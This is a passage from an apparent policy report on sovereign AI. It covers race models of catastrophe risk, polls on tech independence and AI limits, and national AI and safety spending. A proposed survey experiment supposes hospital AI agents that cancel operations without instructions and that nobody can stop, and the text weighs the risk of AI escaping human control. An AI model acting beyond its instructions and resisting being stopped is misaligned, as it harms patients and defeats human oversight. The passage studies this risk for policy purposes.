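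But rhetoric is only one source of enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that enmity, e, can also be high because two states are already rivals, or because the winner's new power would threaten even a state on fairly good terms with it. They presume that the United States would have accepted less danger in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. A government that expects a rival to use AI to dominate it has good reason for a high e, and softer rhetoric would do little to lower it.

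A pooled project can lower both n and e. If five teams with e = 0.4 merge into two, the risk falls from 50% to zero, but if the two blocs become bitter enemies, the risk returns to 50%. Merging reduces n only if the members would otherwise have reached the frontier separately. If Woodward and Rogoyski are right that middle powers would not have done so, a joint frontier laboratory for them would probably add a team. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models an alternative in which the trailing country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it.

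### Whether a careful newcomer helps

Supporters of a public laboratory can object that it would behave differently from the other teams. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they shift spending from safety to speed. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off. But the paper also finds that "cautious public entry" can improve matters in some conditions. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a government project that puts safety first could offer a safer route to the technology and encourage private competitors to be more careful.

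Armstrong and colleagues did not consider a team publicly committed to complete safety, but their model can include one. If such a team joins two others in the case where e = 1 and the risk is 50%, the risk stays at about 50%, whereas an ordinary third team would raise it to 67%. The comm​itted team hardly reduces the risk because it wins only about 4% of the time and its rivals become slightly less careful. Gan reaches a similar result about restraint. If one of three labs slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three do so, it falls to 6%.

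A careful national laboratory is therefore worth more if it can persuade or compel other laboratories to be careful too. It also has to stay careful itself. A ministry that justified its laboratory as a way to catch up will find its caution hard to defend when the laboratory falls behind.

### When losing control is worse than losing the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than a rival's victory. The two are equally bad at e = 1, the highest value they consider. But someone who thinks uncontrolled AI could kill everyone would surely prefer to lose to a rival. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) let the harm from losing control exceed everything a state could win. Two of them work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

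In one model, two states each choose to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. If both think losing control would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If both fear the rival more than losing control, both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. Between these two cases, both may prefer a joint pause but worry that the other will cheat. A confident leader may also pause while the state behind it keeps racing.

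Sovereignty language could encourage either a pause or a race. A speech about humanity losing control makes catastrophe seem worse, which favours a pause, while a speech about subjection to a foreign power makes coming second seem worse, which favours racing. Prime Minister Burnham's statement in November leaned towards the first kind, and the reactions to the June shutdown were mostly of the second. The model does not predict which kind has more effect on governments.

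### Programmes too far behind to race

These formal models describe contests among teams that could win, but most countries have no such team. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains and industrial policy, counts 164 frontier AI models released in 2025. Chinese organisations released 79, American ones 68, and the rest of the world 17. Most formal models of races between states have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that the real contest may also include companies and smaller states.

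In this model, a programme far behind the leaders hardly affects the risk. If everyone knows everyone's capability, e = 1, and the best two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the leader chooses a safety level equal to the gap, 0.2, and the risk is 80%. A national programme with a capability of 0.3 doesn't change that gap, and neither does a subsidy that doubles its capability to 0.6. But if the programme reached 0.85, the gap would shrink to 0.05 and the risk would rise to 95%.

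Weak competitors also have reasons to stay out of a race. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, concludes that a country with little capability does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of Argentina and Brazil, which have the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but have not risked a race. Their model assumes that a state has entered the race, so it cannot explain why most states never tried. This is a serious gap for AI policy, since the main question about sovereignty language is whether it draws new countries into the race.

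If most national programmes are not competing teams in the sense the formal models use, they can affect the race only indirectly, by buying chips, publishing AI models or giving other governments an excuse to weaken regulation.

Government orders for chips give suppliers more money to develop faster ones, which frontier labs also buy. While chips are scarce, though, government purchases leave fewer for frontier labs, so the overall effect could be to speed the leaders up or slow them down. Chips matter more when they go to a close competitor. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms. The leader may race some way ahead of safety research and then pause until either safety research or its rival catches up, so a closer rival means a shorter pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for countries. A country six months behind,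 which at first gets 81% of its progress from the spread of the leader's ideas, needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. Few sovereign computing projects are anywhere near that large.

Published AI models can turn a programme that is far behind into a competitor by letting it start from someone else's work. Yet Gan's paper on racing labs shows that complete openness would end the race. If every lab immediately published every discovery about capability, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have agreed on. Real releases fall well short of this because they come late, leave out private research and reach foreign rivals. A country that publishes a model far behind the frontier, such as one for its own languages, doesn't create a serious competitor or slow the leaders.

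The effect on regulation depends on what governments believe about one another, and those beliefs can be wrong. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build more missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. A government that exaggerates what its national AI model can do could similarly help laboratories in a rival country argue against safety rules. But few national programmes outside China are likely to alarm the US government.

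### A planner's model with no place for loss of control

Race models leave out most of what governments want from sovereignty. *Sovereign AI: Rethinking Autonomy in the Age of Global Interdependence* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025), by two Accenture researchers writing in a personal capacity, focuses on those aims. In its model, a planner divides a budget among four "pillars": data, computing power, models, and norms (local languages and values). Each pillar has diminishing returns, and spending on data and computing power together helps a country control its own models. A weighted sum of the pillars gives a sovereignty score, S.

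The planner also chooses a level of openness, O, from 0 for a country that does everything alone to 1 for one that is fully connected to foreign partners. The aim is to maximise

αS + (1 − α)G(O) − λP(O).

The weight α is how much the planner values sovereignty compared with the benefits of openness, G(O), which grow more slowly as openness increases. The last term subtracts the risk of openness, P(O) = pO, multiplied by the planner's sensitivity to risk, λ. If G(O) = g ln(1 + kO), the best level of openness is (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k, as long as that lies between 0 and 1. For example, with α = 0.5, g = 2 and k = 4, doubling λp from 1 to 2 cuts the best level from 0.75 to 0.25.

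In Singh and Sengupta's model, "risk" means exposure to foreigners. They describe it as "exposure or dependency risks" and suggest measuring it by the cost of leaving a supplier, the sensitivity of the data and the difficulty of complying with rules across borders. Risk in their formula is zero when openness is zero, so a country that cut itself off from the world and built a powerful system nobody could stop would have no risk by this measure. It could also get a high sovereignty score for its data, computing power and domestic AI model.

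Singh and Sengupta's practical advice would do more than their formula to help people keep control of AI. They warn that a model's behaviour may shift after repeated updates, and they want governments to monitor such changes, audit high-risk systems and report serious incidents. But the formula assigns no value to preventing a disaster, so a finance ministry that followed it alone would have little reason to fund these measures.

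The model does not necessarily imply that countries should race, either. For India, where public money is scarce, Singh and Sengupta recommend smaller models adapted to health, farming and welfare programmes over "chasing a single frontier LLM" (large language model). They think Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can afford much more, but also advise them to keep working with foreign companies. A government can therefore take sovereignty seriously and still conclude that building a frontier model is a poor use of its budget.

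This calculation includes no rivals, so it cannot show how one country's spending changes another's. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, include rivals in a causal diagram that has no numbers. They expect that arms races might follow if governments start basing decisions on their adversaries' relative AI power. But they measure national AI power by computing capacity and the number of frontier models, so a country can rise on their scale without getting better at directing its systems.

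Singh and Sengupta's formula would need another penalty term to cover loss of control. This term would rise with the capability of the country's own models, fall with testing and oversight, and remain even when openness is zero. It would also depend partly on what other countries build and how carefully they build it, so a planner could not calculate it from the national budget alone.

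## What surveys and framing experiments show

In several of the formal models, whether a state races or holds back depends on whether it fears losing control of AI more than it fears a rival. Pollsters can't survey a government's fears, but they have asked voters about dependence on foreign technology and about the dangers of advanced AI, usually in separate surveys. Most Europeans want less dependence, and most people in the countries surveyed want strict rules for AI. Only an experiment can show whether talk of dependence changes what people want done about the dangers, and researchers have run few that come close to testing this.

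### Independence from foreign technology

The broadest figures come from a Special Eurobarometer, an official EU opinion survey, based on interviews from February and March 2026. According to the European Commission's *2026 State of the Digital Decade package* (2026), 82% of Europeans favour reducing dependence on non-EU suppliers and 85% support investment in digital infrastructure developed in the EU.

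Agreeing with statements like these requires no sacrifice. Support fell to 58% when interviewers asked whether people would switch to an EU-based provider "even if it means slightly higher costs", as worded in Womandigital's *Digital Decade 2026* (2026). Countries also differed more when the question mentioned higher costs. *Europeans want less dependence on foreign technologies, study finds* (Trindade Pereira, 2026) reports that 76% of Danes would switch but only 35% of Estonians.

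Two YouGov polls, a month apart, show how much results depend on the question asked. Both covered France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain, with more than 1,000 people in each. *Almost Two-Thirds of Europeans Back Replacing US Tech, Poll Finds* (Scott, 2026) reports that in March 2026, just over 60% of respondents thought it a good idea to replace American services such as data storage and email with European ones, and 13% thought it a bad idea. Respondents were evenly split on whether this was realistic.

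In April, YouGov asked people to assume that all providers follow EU rules, and then to choose whether Europeans should be able to use any provider, wherever it has its headquarters, or only providers based in the EU. In YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2026), support for free choice ranged from 52% in France to 67% in Poland, and support for the restriction ranged from 21% to 29%. When people named the two things that matter most to them in a provider, at most 14% in any country chose a headquarters in the EU or an allied country.

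BSA (2026), the software industry group that commissioned the April questions, concludes that Europeans care about quality, price and security rather than location. That may be true of people choosing an email account, but the respondents were not choosing a supplier for their country's hospitals. The two polls are also compatible, since someone can want European services to exist without wanting to ban non-European ones.

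Opinion has not obviously shifted since the June shutdown of Anthropic's models. In Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Mehrheit der Europäer:innen befürwortet digitale Alternativen aus Europa* (2026), published in November, 67% of respondents across the EU said they would prefer European AI, social media and cloud services if these had comparable functions. No earlier poll asked quite the same question, so the figure cannot show whether the shutdown had any effect.

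Few people have acted on this preference. In a survey of 1,004 people in Germany, reported by the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, only 6% used European AI applications or chatbots. Some of the rest may not know of a European product they consider as good as the alternatives, but the gap between stated preference and use is a reason to discount what people tell pollsters they would buy.

Wanting independence does not seem to make Europeans hostile to other countries. In March 2026, 78% of respondents in Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Europe's Call for Greater Independence* (2026) thought international relations thrive on cooperation rather than competition. In the race models, danger rises with enmity, and these respondents do not sound strongly hostile to anyone.

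### Limits on advanced AI

Campaigners have paid for most of the polls that mention superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 73% of American adults want slow, heavily regulated development and 64% want an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The October 2025 press release for the Statement on Superintelligence gives the same 64% figure for a different proposal, that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The pause would stop work that many companies are doing now, whereas the second proposal might allow most of it to continue.

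Only 5% of respondents wanted development "as quickly as possible". Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, turned this into the claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure counts everyone who was unsure or wanted a moderate pace as an opponent of racing.

British polling shows a similar spread. *2025 Poll Results* (2025), from ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, reports a YouGov finding that 73% favour halting its quick development. Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* reports that, in a YouGov survey of 2,344 adults, 60% supported a ban on developing "smarter-than-human" models and 87% wanted laws requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. If developers cannot yet supply that proof, as the AI Security Institute's warning suggests, such laws would keep these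 models off the market, so some supporters may be backing a stricter policy than they realise.

American voters also prefer regulating AI to banning it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters, conducted on 10 and 11 June, just before the US government's order against Anthropic on 12 June. Respondents chose between pairs of policies, and mandatory safety standards beat every alternative, including a ban and no regulation. A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems was supported by 86% of respondents. Campaigners for a ban therefore cannot count everyone who wants AI regulated as a supporter.

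Americans seem to want both to lead China in AI and to have stricter rules for it, and to put the rules first when they cannot have both. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* shows the support for leadership, and only 22% of the 3,488 adults whom Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed in June thought American leadership not too important or not at all important. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that in April a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were less keen on regulation than Democrats or independents. Jones (2026), *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a similar result from a March poll, though a campaign by artists and musicians worried about AI commissioned the poll. These answers might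 change if China had just overtaken the American laboratories.

### Brazil, India and South Africa

The best evidence from poorer countries is *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a seven-country study that includes Brazil, India and South Africa. It uses a conjoint experiment, in which researchers show people proposals with randomly varied features and infer from their choices how much each feature matters. On average, respondents preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation, and preferred international rules to national ones. In a separate question, they rated how far they agreed "that AI requires regulation" on a seven-point scale. People who saw AI as a high risk, or knew more about it, agreed more strongly, while political ideology and trust in government made no difference.

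A preference for international rules is encouraging for a safety coalition, because one might have expected people in former colonies to defend their country's right to make its own. That preference might not survive if the United States and China wrote the rules. Trust in national regulation is also substantial. Across 25 countries surveyed by Pew Research Center (2025), a median of 55% of people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, with the highest share in India and the lowest in Greece.

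Neither study measures public support for replacing American technology or prohibiting superintelligence. No published poll from Brazil, India or any African country seems to cover both topics.

### The same people, asked about both

The Eurobarometer comes closest to covering both sovereignty and control of AI with the same respondents. Interviewers asked the questions on dependence and also whether AI "should be carefully regulated to ensure safety", even if developers face some constraints. The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026) reports that 80% agreed, while 15% wanted as few restrictions as possible, even at some risk to safety. In the same survey, 74% wanted support for EU companies to develop European-owned AI tools. None of these questions mentions superintelligence or loss of control.

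The published totals imply that at least 62% of respondents favoured both less dependence and careful regulation, assuming everyone answered both questions. Since 18% did not favour less dependence and 20% did not favour careful regulation, these groups together make up at most 38% of respondents. By the same arithmetic, at least 54% wanted both European-owned AI and careful regulation.

Most Europeans see independence and safety rules as compatible. The overlap between the two wishes does not show that one causes the other, and some of it may come from people agreeing with anything that sounds sensible. In the same survey, 80% also thought it important to make the EU a global leader in technological infrastructure, but respondents did not have to say what they would give up for that.

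At the end of January 2026, the Italian research company SWG asked people in all 27 EU countries whether Europe had fallen behind in technology and whether catching up would mean giving up its rules. *The urgent need for Europe* (Luna, 2026) reports that 55% saw European AI and cloud services as a top priority. About 60% considered rules and principles to be Europe's real strength, and saw the race run by countries such as the United States as "unregulated and irresponsible". In this survey, Europeans who wanted to catch up did not generally want to do so by deregulating. But those rules were mostly about privacy, online platforms and ordinary uses of AI, and few respondents can have been thinking about AI systems escaping human control.

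### Experiments on wording

An experiment can show what changes the opinions that polls record. Researchers randomly assign people to read different texts, so any later difference between the groups, beyond chance, must come from the texts.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early framing experiment, from a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. Everyone read that the United States and China were investing billions in AI for weapons, surveillance and cyber operations. Some also read a short news article that either urged America to stay ahead of China, warned that an arms race could end in catastrophe, or appealed to common humanity. All respondents then rated their agreement with investing more in military AI and with cooperating with China to avoid the dangers of a race. Those who had read the warning agreed more with cooperation than with investment. The other groups,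 including those who had read the nationalist article, supported the two about equally, which suggests that many people saw no conflict between them until the danger was explained.

The closest test of sovereignty wording is a German experiment on data centres, *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*. Reminding people of digital sovereignty raised their support for building more data centres only marginally, and support varied much more with the details of the project. This is evidence that the word "sovereignty" does not strongly sway the public, at least in Germany. However, most Germans may already have worried about dependence and taken it into account before the experiment. The result also may not apply to frontier models, because a data centre brings noise and higher electricity bills to its neighbours, who may weigh those more heavily than arguments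 about the nation.

Who delivers a message may matter as much as what it says. Focaldata, a British polling company, tested messages on digital sovereignty in the UK and found a 14-point gap between the most and least effective messengers. People from the army, the health service and British business strengthened support, while American technology magnates and British politicians tended to weaken it. Focaldata thinks few voters could define digital sovereignty, which would help explain why their views on it are so easy to change.

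*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) measured people's sense of control directly. Each participant read three descriptions of government work done with or without AI. The researchers varied whether the descriptions drew attention to how hard the system is to check, how dependent the government is on it, and how hard its decisions are to challenge. Participants felt less in control and trusted the government less when these problems were prominent. The experiment dealt with dependence on AI regardless of its origin, so it shows how to measure people's sense of control but does not separate foreign control from loss of human control.

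### A test that would separate the two

No published experiment appears to describe the same AI problem to some people as foreign dependence and to others as loss of human control. Such a test would be fairly simple to run. Everyone would read the same news story about a foreign company whose AI agents schedule operations in the country's hospitals. For two days the agents cancel operations without instructions, and nobody can stop them. The company then withdraws the service without consulting the government. Only the story's final paragraph would differ, with four versions of equal length, one for each group.

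| Group | What the final paragraph emphasises |
|---|---|
| Neither | How hospitals schedule operations on paper |
| Foreign dependence | A company abroad could withdraw a service that the country's hospitals needed |
| Loss of human control | Neither hospital staff nor the company's engineers could direct the agents |
| Both | The company's power to withdraw the service, and everyone's inability to direct the agents |

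Participants would then answer yes or no to two proposals. The first is public money for a national model as capable as the world's best, and the second is an international limit on the most capable AI systems that would also bind their own country. A last question would tell them that the limit would rule out the national model and ask them to choose between the two.

The most useful comparison is between the "both" group and the group that read only about loss of human control. If the "both" group supports the limit more, sovereignty language is winning new supporters for the safety demand. If it supports the limit no more but favors the national model more strongly, the language has mainly added a reason to race. If it supports the limit less, that would mean worry about foreigners had displaced concern about losing control of AI.

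The sample would have to be large. Suppose about half of each group supports the limit. For an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people,

or about 6,300 in each country. An ordinary national poll of 1,000 people, split four ways, could reliably detect only differences of about 12 or 13 points.

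Researchers should run the test in at least one European country and one such as Brazil or India, where foreign dependence has a colonial history. They should also ask the same people the questions again a month later, because the effect of reading one short text usually fades. Even the second round would be only a rough guide to the effect of a real campaign, which repeats its message for years but also faces replies from opponents.

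### Voters and ministers

A government may act quite differently from how its voters tell pollsters they want it to act. The Eurobarometer, in which 80% of Europeans wanted AI carefully regulated, came out a day after the European Parliament voted to postpone some of the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems, according to The Brussels Times. Governments also pursue sovereignty without much public attention. In January 2026, France announced that its officials would replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French service by 2027, but Scott reports that two months later, 89% of French respondents had heard little or nothing about the plan.

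The argument about racing China seems to work better on politicians than on voters. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes American policymakers routinely using it against regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The voters in Change Research's survey mostly disagreed. A frame can therefore speed up a race without persuading the public if it persuades the people who write budgets and laws. Surveys of voters would not detect its influence on those people.

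AI may come to decide more votes than it does now, which would make it harder for politicians to ignore a large majority on the subject. Public First, a British research company, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Nigeria and South Africa. GZERO Media (2026) reported in June that just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security.

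## What national AI programmes have bought, and how much of it is safety

If talk of sovereignty pushes governments into an AI race, the effect should show in what they buy. Since 2023, governments outside the United States and China have announced a lot of AI spending, most of it on computing power and much of it with American suppliers. They have put far less into testing AI systems or learning how to control them. But few have bought anything that could compete at the frontier.

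### 184 projects

The fullest count is the *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. To be included, a project needs a documented government instrument such as a law or contract, a material contribution of money or resources, and an explicit aim of treating domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset. The index excludes the United States and China.

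Chavez's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that the April edition of the index listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), with data to the end of June, reports 184 projects in 67 countries. India had the most, with 11. The count for January 2023 was only one, but that means little because the index includes only projects that governments announced or activated after 1 December 2022.

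Infrastructure makes up 59% of the projects in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, models 32% and data 9%. Infrastructure includes data centres, supercomputers and schemes that give local users computing time. Its share is growing, and it accounted for 80% of the projects that governments launched in the first half of 2026.

The money is much more concentrated than the projects. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment, and the ten largest spenders for about 90%. Outside that group, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. These figures include both money governments have spent and money they have only said they intend to spend.

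A model project also needs only $250,000 of public money to qualify, and it then counts for as much in the project total as Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion government cloud. That probably explains why the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) gives a different impression, counting more than 60 countries with a national AI strategy but only "a handful" that have backed one with dedicated money for sovereign computing.

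The index has no category for safety, but that does not show that governments neglect it. CNAS excludes purely regulatory programmes, so an institute that only tests models would not appear, however large its budget. The index also cannot show what effect the word "sovereign" has had, because CNAS included only projects with a sovereign aim, so the index has no similar projects without one for comparison. Finding out about safety requires looking at individual programmes.

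### The gigafactories

The European Commission opened bidding for up to seven AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Each would hold at least 100,000 advanced chips and have about four times the power of the largest data centre now running in the EU. The aim is to train frontier models without depending on the United States, as Stan explains in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (2026). The Commission wants about €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors.

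Most of that money is not yet certain. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU has committed €1 billion, and another €4 billion depends on a budget that governments have yet to adopt. The EU promises to buy computing time once a site is running, but it will not pay for construction. Its contribution is capped at 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match it. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports that up to €200 million of Portuguese public money for computing time would attract the same amount from the EU's supercomputing body. The private partners have to finance construction first and find customers for the remaining capacity.

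In September 2025, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called the private sector's response to the idea of AI gigafactories "overwhelming". Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had received no bids three weeks before the first deadline of 12 November 2026, and that it extended the deadline to 3 December. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports that the Commission later moved the date for one part of the call to 30 December. In Novinky.cz's *Čekání na AI gigafactory se protáhne. Brusel posunul termín* (2026), the Czech bidder České Radiokomunikace gives a deadline of 4 February 2027, which may apply to the other part.

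The absence of early bids proves little, since companies seldom submit large bids weeks early. Spain has a consortium that includes Santander and Telefónica, and the Czech company still wants to take part, though one of its managers complained to Sedlák, in *Sliby vs. realita*, that another unexpected delay did not look very professional. Even so, the Commission hopes only to start construction in 2027. The EU's earlier and smaller investments have done better. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) places JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany, among the world's ten most powerful, and a second European system of that class is due in 2027.

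A gigafactory houses chips rather than developing models, so its safety rules would have to be conditions that its operator sets for the companies training models there. Open Future describes conditions on ownership, customers and sovereignty, but none on testing a model or stopping a training run. The AI Act would apply to models that tenants offer in Europe, but would do less about those they keep for internal use.

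The Commission could close some of this gap cheaply. Contracts could require tenants to notify the AI Office before very large training runs. The public buyers could also reserve part of their guaranteed computing time for people who test models. One per cent of one gigafactory's capacity would be 1,000 chips, more than most academic safety researchers have ever had.

### Mistral

Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, of which €1.3 billion came from ASML, the Dutch company that makes machines for producing advanced chips. Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, also owns shares. Direct public money is therefore a small part of Mistral's funding, and much of the state's help has been political. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) describes how French officials used the Paris AI summit of February 2025 to promote the company and attract capital, while President Macron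 courted investors with pledges to "simplify" EU rules.

That help has at times included efforts to weaken safety rules. In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding requirements. France's Mistral had lobbied against the requirements, and Germany had its own national champion, Aleph Alpha. The proposal failed, and the final law included binding duties for the most capable models. This is the best European evidence that a national champion can make its government more reluctant to regulate, although governments worried about industry in general might have resisted the requirements anyway.

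Mistral's record is mixed. It signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, promising to publish a framework for severe risks before the Paris summit, but missed that deadline. In July 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other business leaders in asking the EU to delay parts of the AI Act by two years. Within days, Mistral agreed to sign the EU's code of practice.

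Under the code, Mistral must write a safety framework for any model in the most capable class, give the framework to the AI Office, and usually have outside experts test the model. It has to publish a summary only if doing so helps to manage the risk, so the public may know less about Mistral's safety work than the regulator does. Mistral has not disclosed how much it spends on safety.

### India

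India, unusually, has published a budget line for safety. In March 2024 its government approved the IndiaAI Mission with a five-year budget of about ₹10,372 crore ($1.25 billion). The largest share, around $550 million, was for computing power. "Safe and Trusted AI" received ₹20.46 crore (about $2.5 million), or 0.2% of the total. The government later awarded nearly fifty times the safety budget to BharatGen, a university-led project to build Indian models.

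Most of the early projects under the safety heading dealt with bias, deepfakes, privacy and similar problems. These problems matter a good deal in India, where a system may work badly in most of the languages people speak, but they have little to do with whether people can stop an AI agent. In January 2025, India announced a safety institute, set up as a network of existing universities and other bodies.

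No Indian company signed the Seoul commitments, including Sarvam, the start-up that trained one of the national models shown at the Delhi summit in February 2026. Indian developers did join voluntary commitments at Delhi on sharing data about how people use AI and testing models in more languages. India's national models are far enough from the frontier that the lack of a plan for loss of control is not alarming at present, but it would be if the country's computing programme grew tenfold while spending on safety stayed the same.

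| | EU gigafactories | Mistral | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | €10 billion public and €20 billion private planned; €1 billion of EU money committed | €1.7 billion raised in 2025, mostly private | $1.25 billion of public money over five years |
| Published safety framework | Not applicable to a data centre | Promised in 2024, but missed the 2025 deadline | None from Sarvam by the time of the Delhi summit |
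| Independent testing | No known condition on tenants | The EU code usually requires it for the most capable models | No known requirement before release |
| Frontier safety commitment or code | Depends on each tenant | Seoul commitments and EU code | Neither; Delhi commitments on usage data and languages |
| Stated safety budget | None | None | $2.5 million |

National programmes elsewhere show that sovereign ambitions and published safety frameworks can coexist. G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Naver of South Korea both signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks. Publishing a framework does not mean a company follows it, but it lets outsiders compare the company's conduct with its commitments.

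### Spending on safety institutes

Four governments have published figures that allow a rough comparison between building AI capacity and checking AI systems.

| Government | For capacity | For safety | Safety as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$2 billion for computing, from 2024 | C$50 million over five years for a safety institute | 2.5% |
| EU | €1 billion committed to gigafactories | About €9 million for tests of dangerous capabilities | 0.9% |
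| India | $1.25 billion for the IndiaAI Mission | $2.5 million of that total | 0.2% |
| Britain | £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit | £66 million a year for the AI Security Institute | About 50% over four years |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The EU's €9 million is a 2025 contract for outside help, and one part of it covers loss of control. The figure excludes AI Office salaries. Britain's share would drop to about a fifth if the capacity column included the £750 million it has promised for a supercomputer in Edinburgh.

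Safety's small share of spending also exaggerates its neglect, because safety work mainly requires people, who cost far less than chips. It is more useful to ask whether the safety money can pay for a competent team. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national ability to test models costs tens of millions of dollars a year. Britain spends that much, but Canada's C$10 million a year falls short, and India's half a million dollars a year is far below it.

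Britain's institute also does work that other countries can use, so 67 separate institutes aren't needed. But a country with no testers of its own must rely on others to tell it what a model does, which fits poorly with a programme meant to make it independent.

### "Sovereign" as a sales pitch

Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion project is called the Sovereign AI Cloud. Oracle operates it, Nvidia supplies more than 4,000 of its chips, and Deloitte helps deploy it. All three are American companies. The project is "sovereign" in that government data stays in the emirate and local companies provide some of the infrastructure.

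CNAS finds that more than three-fifths of the national infrastructure and model projects it tracks disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia's chips are in 45% of the infrastructure projects, and the company told investors in August 2025 to expect more than $20 billion in sovereign AI revenue that year. Of the 25 model projects that name the existing model they built on, 14 used Meta's Llama.

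Keeping data at home offers limited protection when the operator is American, because American courts can order a company to hand over data it holds abroad. In June 2025, a French senator asked Microsoft's head of legal affairs in France whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never be handed over this way without French approval. He said under oath that he could not, but added that it had not happened so far.

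The gigafactories may have the same weakness. The tender allows large American cloud companies to be founding customers, and Open Future points out that the services they sell from a site may fall outside the sovereignty conditions. Public guarantees would then help pay for expansion by the companies that Europe is trying to depend on less. The chips will be American too, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm as part of a trade deal.

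A local data centre has real advantages, including jobs and shorter delays, and officials may understand well what they are buying. But their planning documents give some reason for doubt. Liu and Turobov (2026) examined 117 policy documents in *AI supply chain country report* and found that governments tend to name finished things such as language models and investments, but miss the materials, packaging and networking equipment that make them work. They also warn that hosting an activity, or being home to the company that does it, does not by itself give a government control.

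For human control, the detailed terms of these contracts matter more than the brand. A ministry could ask for the right to suspend a model immediately, to see complete records of what its agents have done, and to let independent testers in. A domestic operator could refuse terms that an American one might accept.

### The dispute over what to build

The scenario *Europe 2031* appeared on 11 June 2026, the day before the American order against Anthropic. It follows a civil servant who fails to persuade superiors to invest in AI, and by 2031 the EU is close to breaking up. Caudron, in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, summarises its main recommendation as a huge expansion of computing power, helped by special AI zones and lighter regulation. In that summary, the danger is Europe's irrelevance, and the safeguards are guaranteed access to foreign models and European jurisdiction over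 the data centres. Neither safeguard would help much if the models stopped following instructions, and lighter regulation could make such a failure harder to notice.

Anton Leicht thinks most such proposals are far too small. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that it would cost a coalition led by the EU, Canada and Australia about $500 billion to build a frontier laboratory in four years, but admits that the figures could be well off.

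| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips, with data centres to house them | $275–300 billion |
| Payments and subsidies to keep voters and local communities on side | $80 billion |
| Staff, including buying researchers out of American contracts | $65 billion |
| Existing companies such as Mistral | $25 billion |
| Rented and requisitioned computing power at the start | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
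| Foreign AI agents to help write the code | $3 billion |

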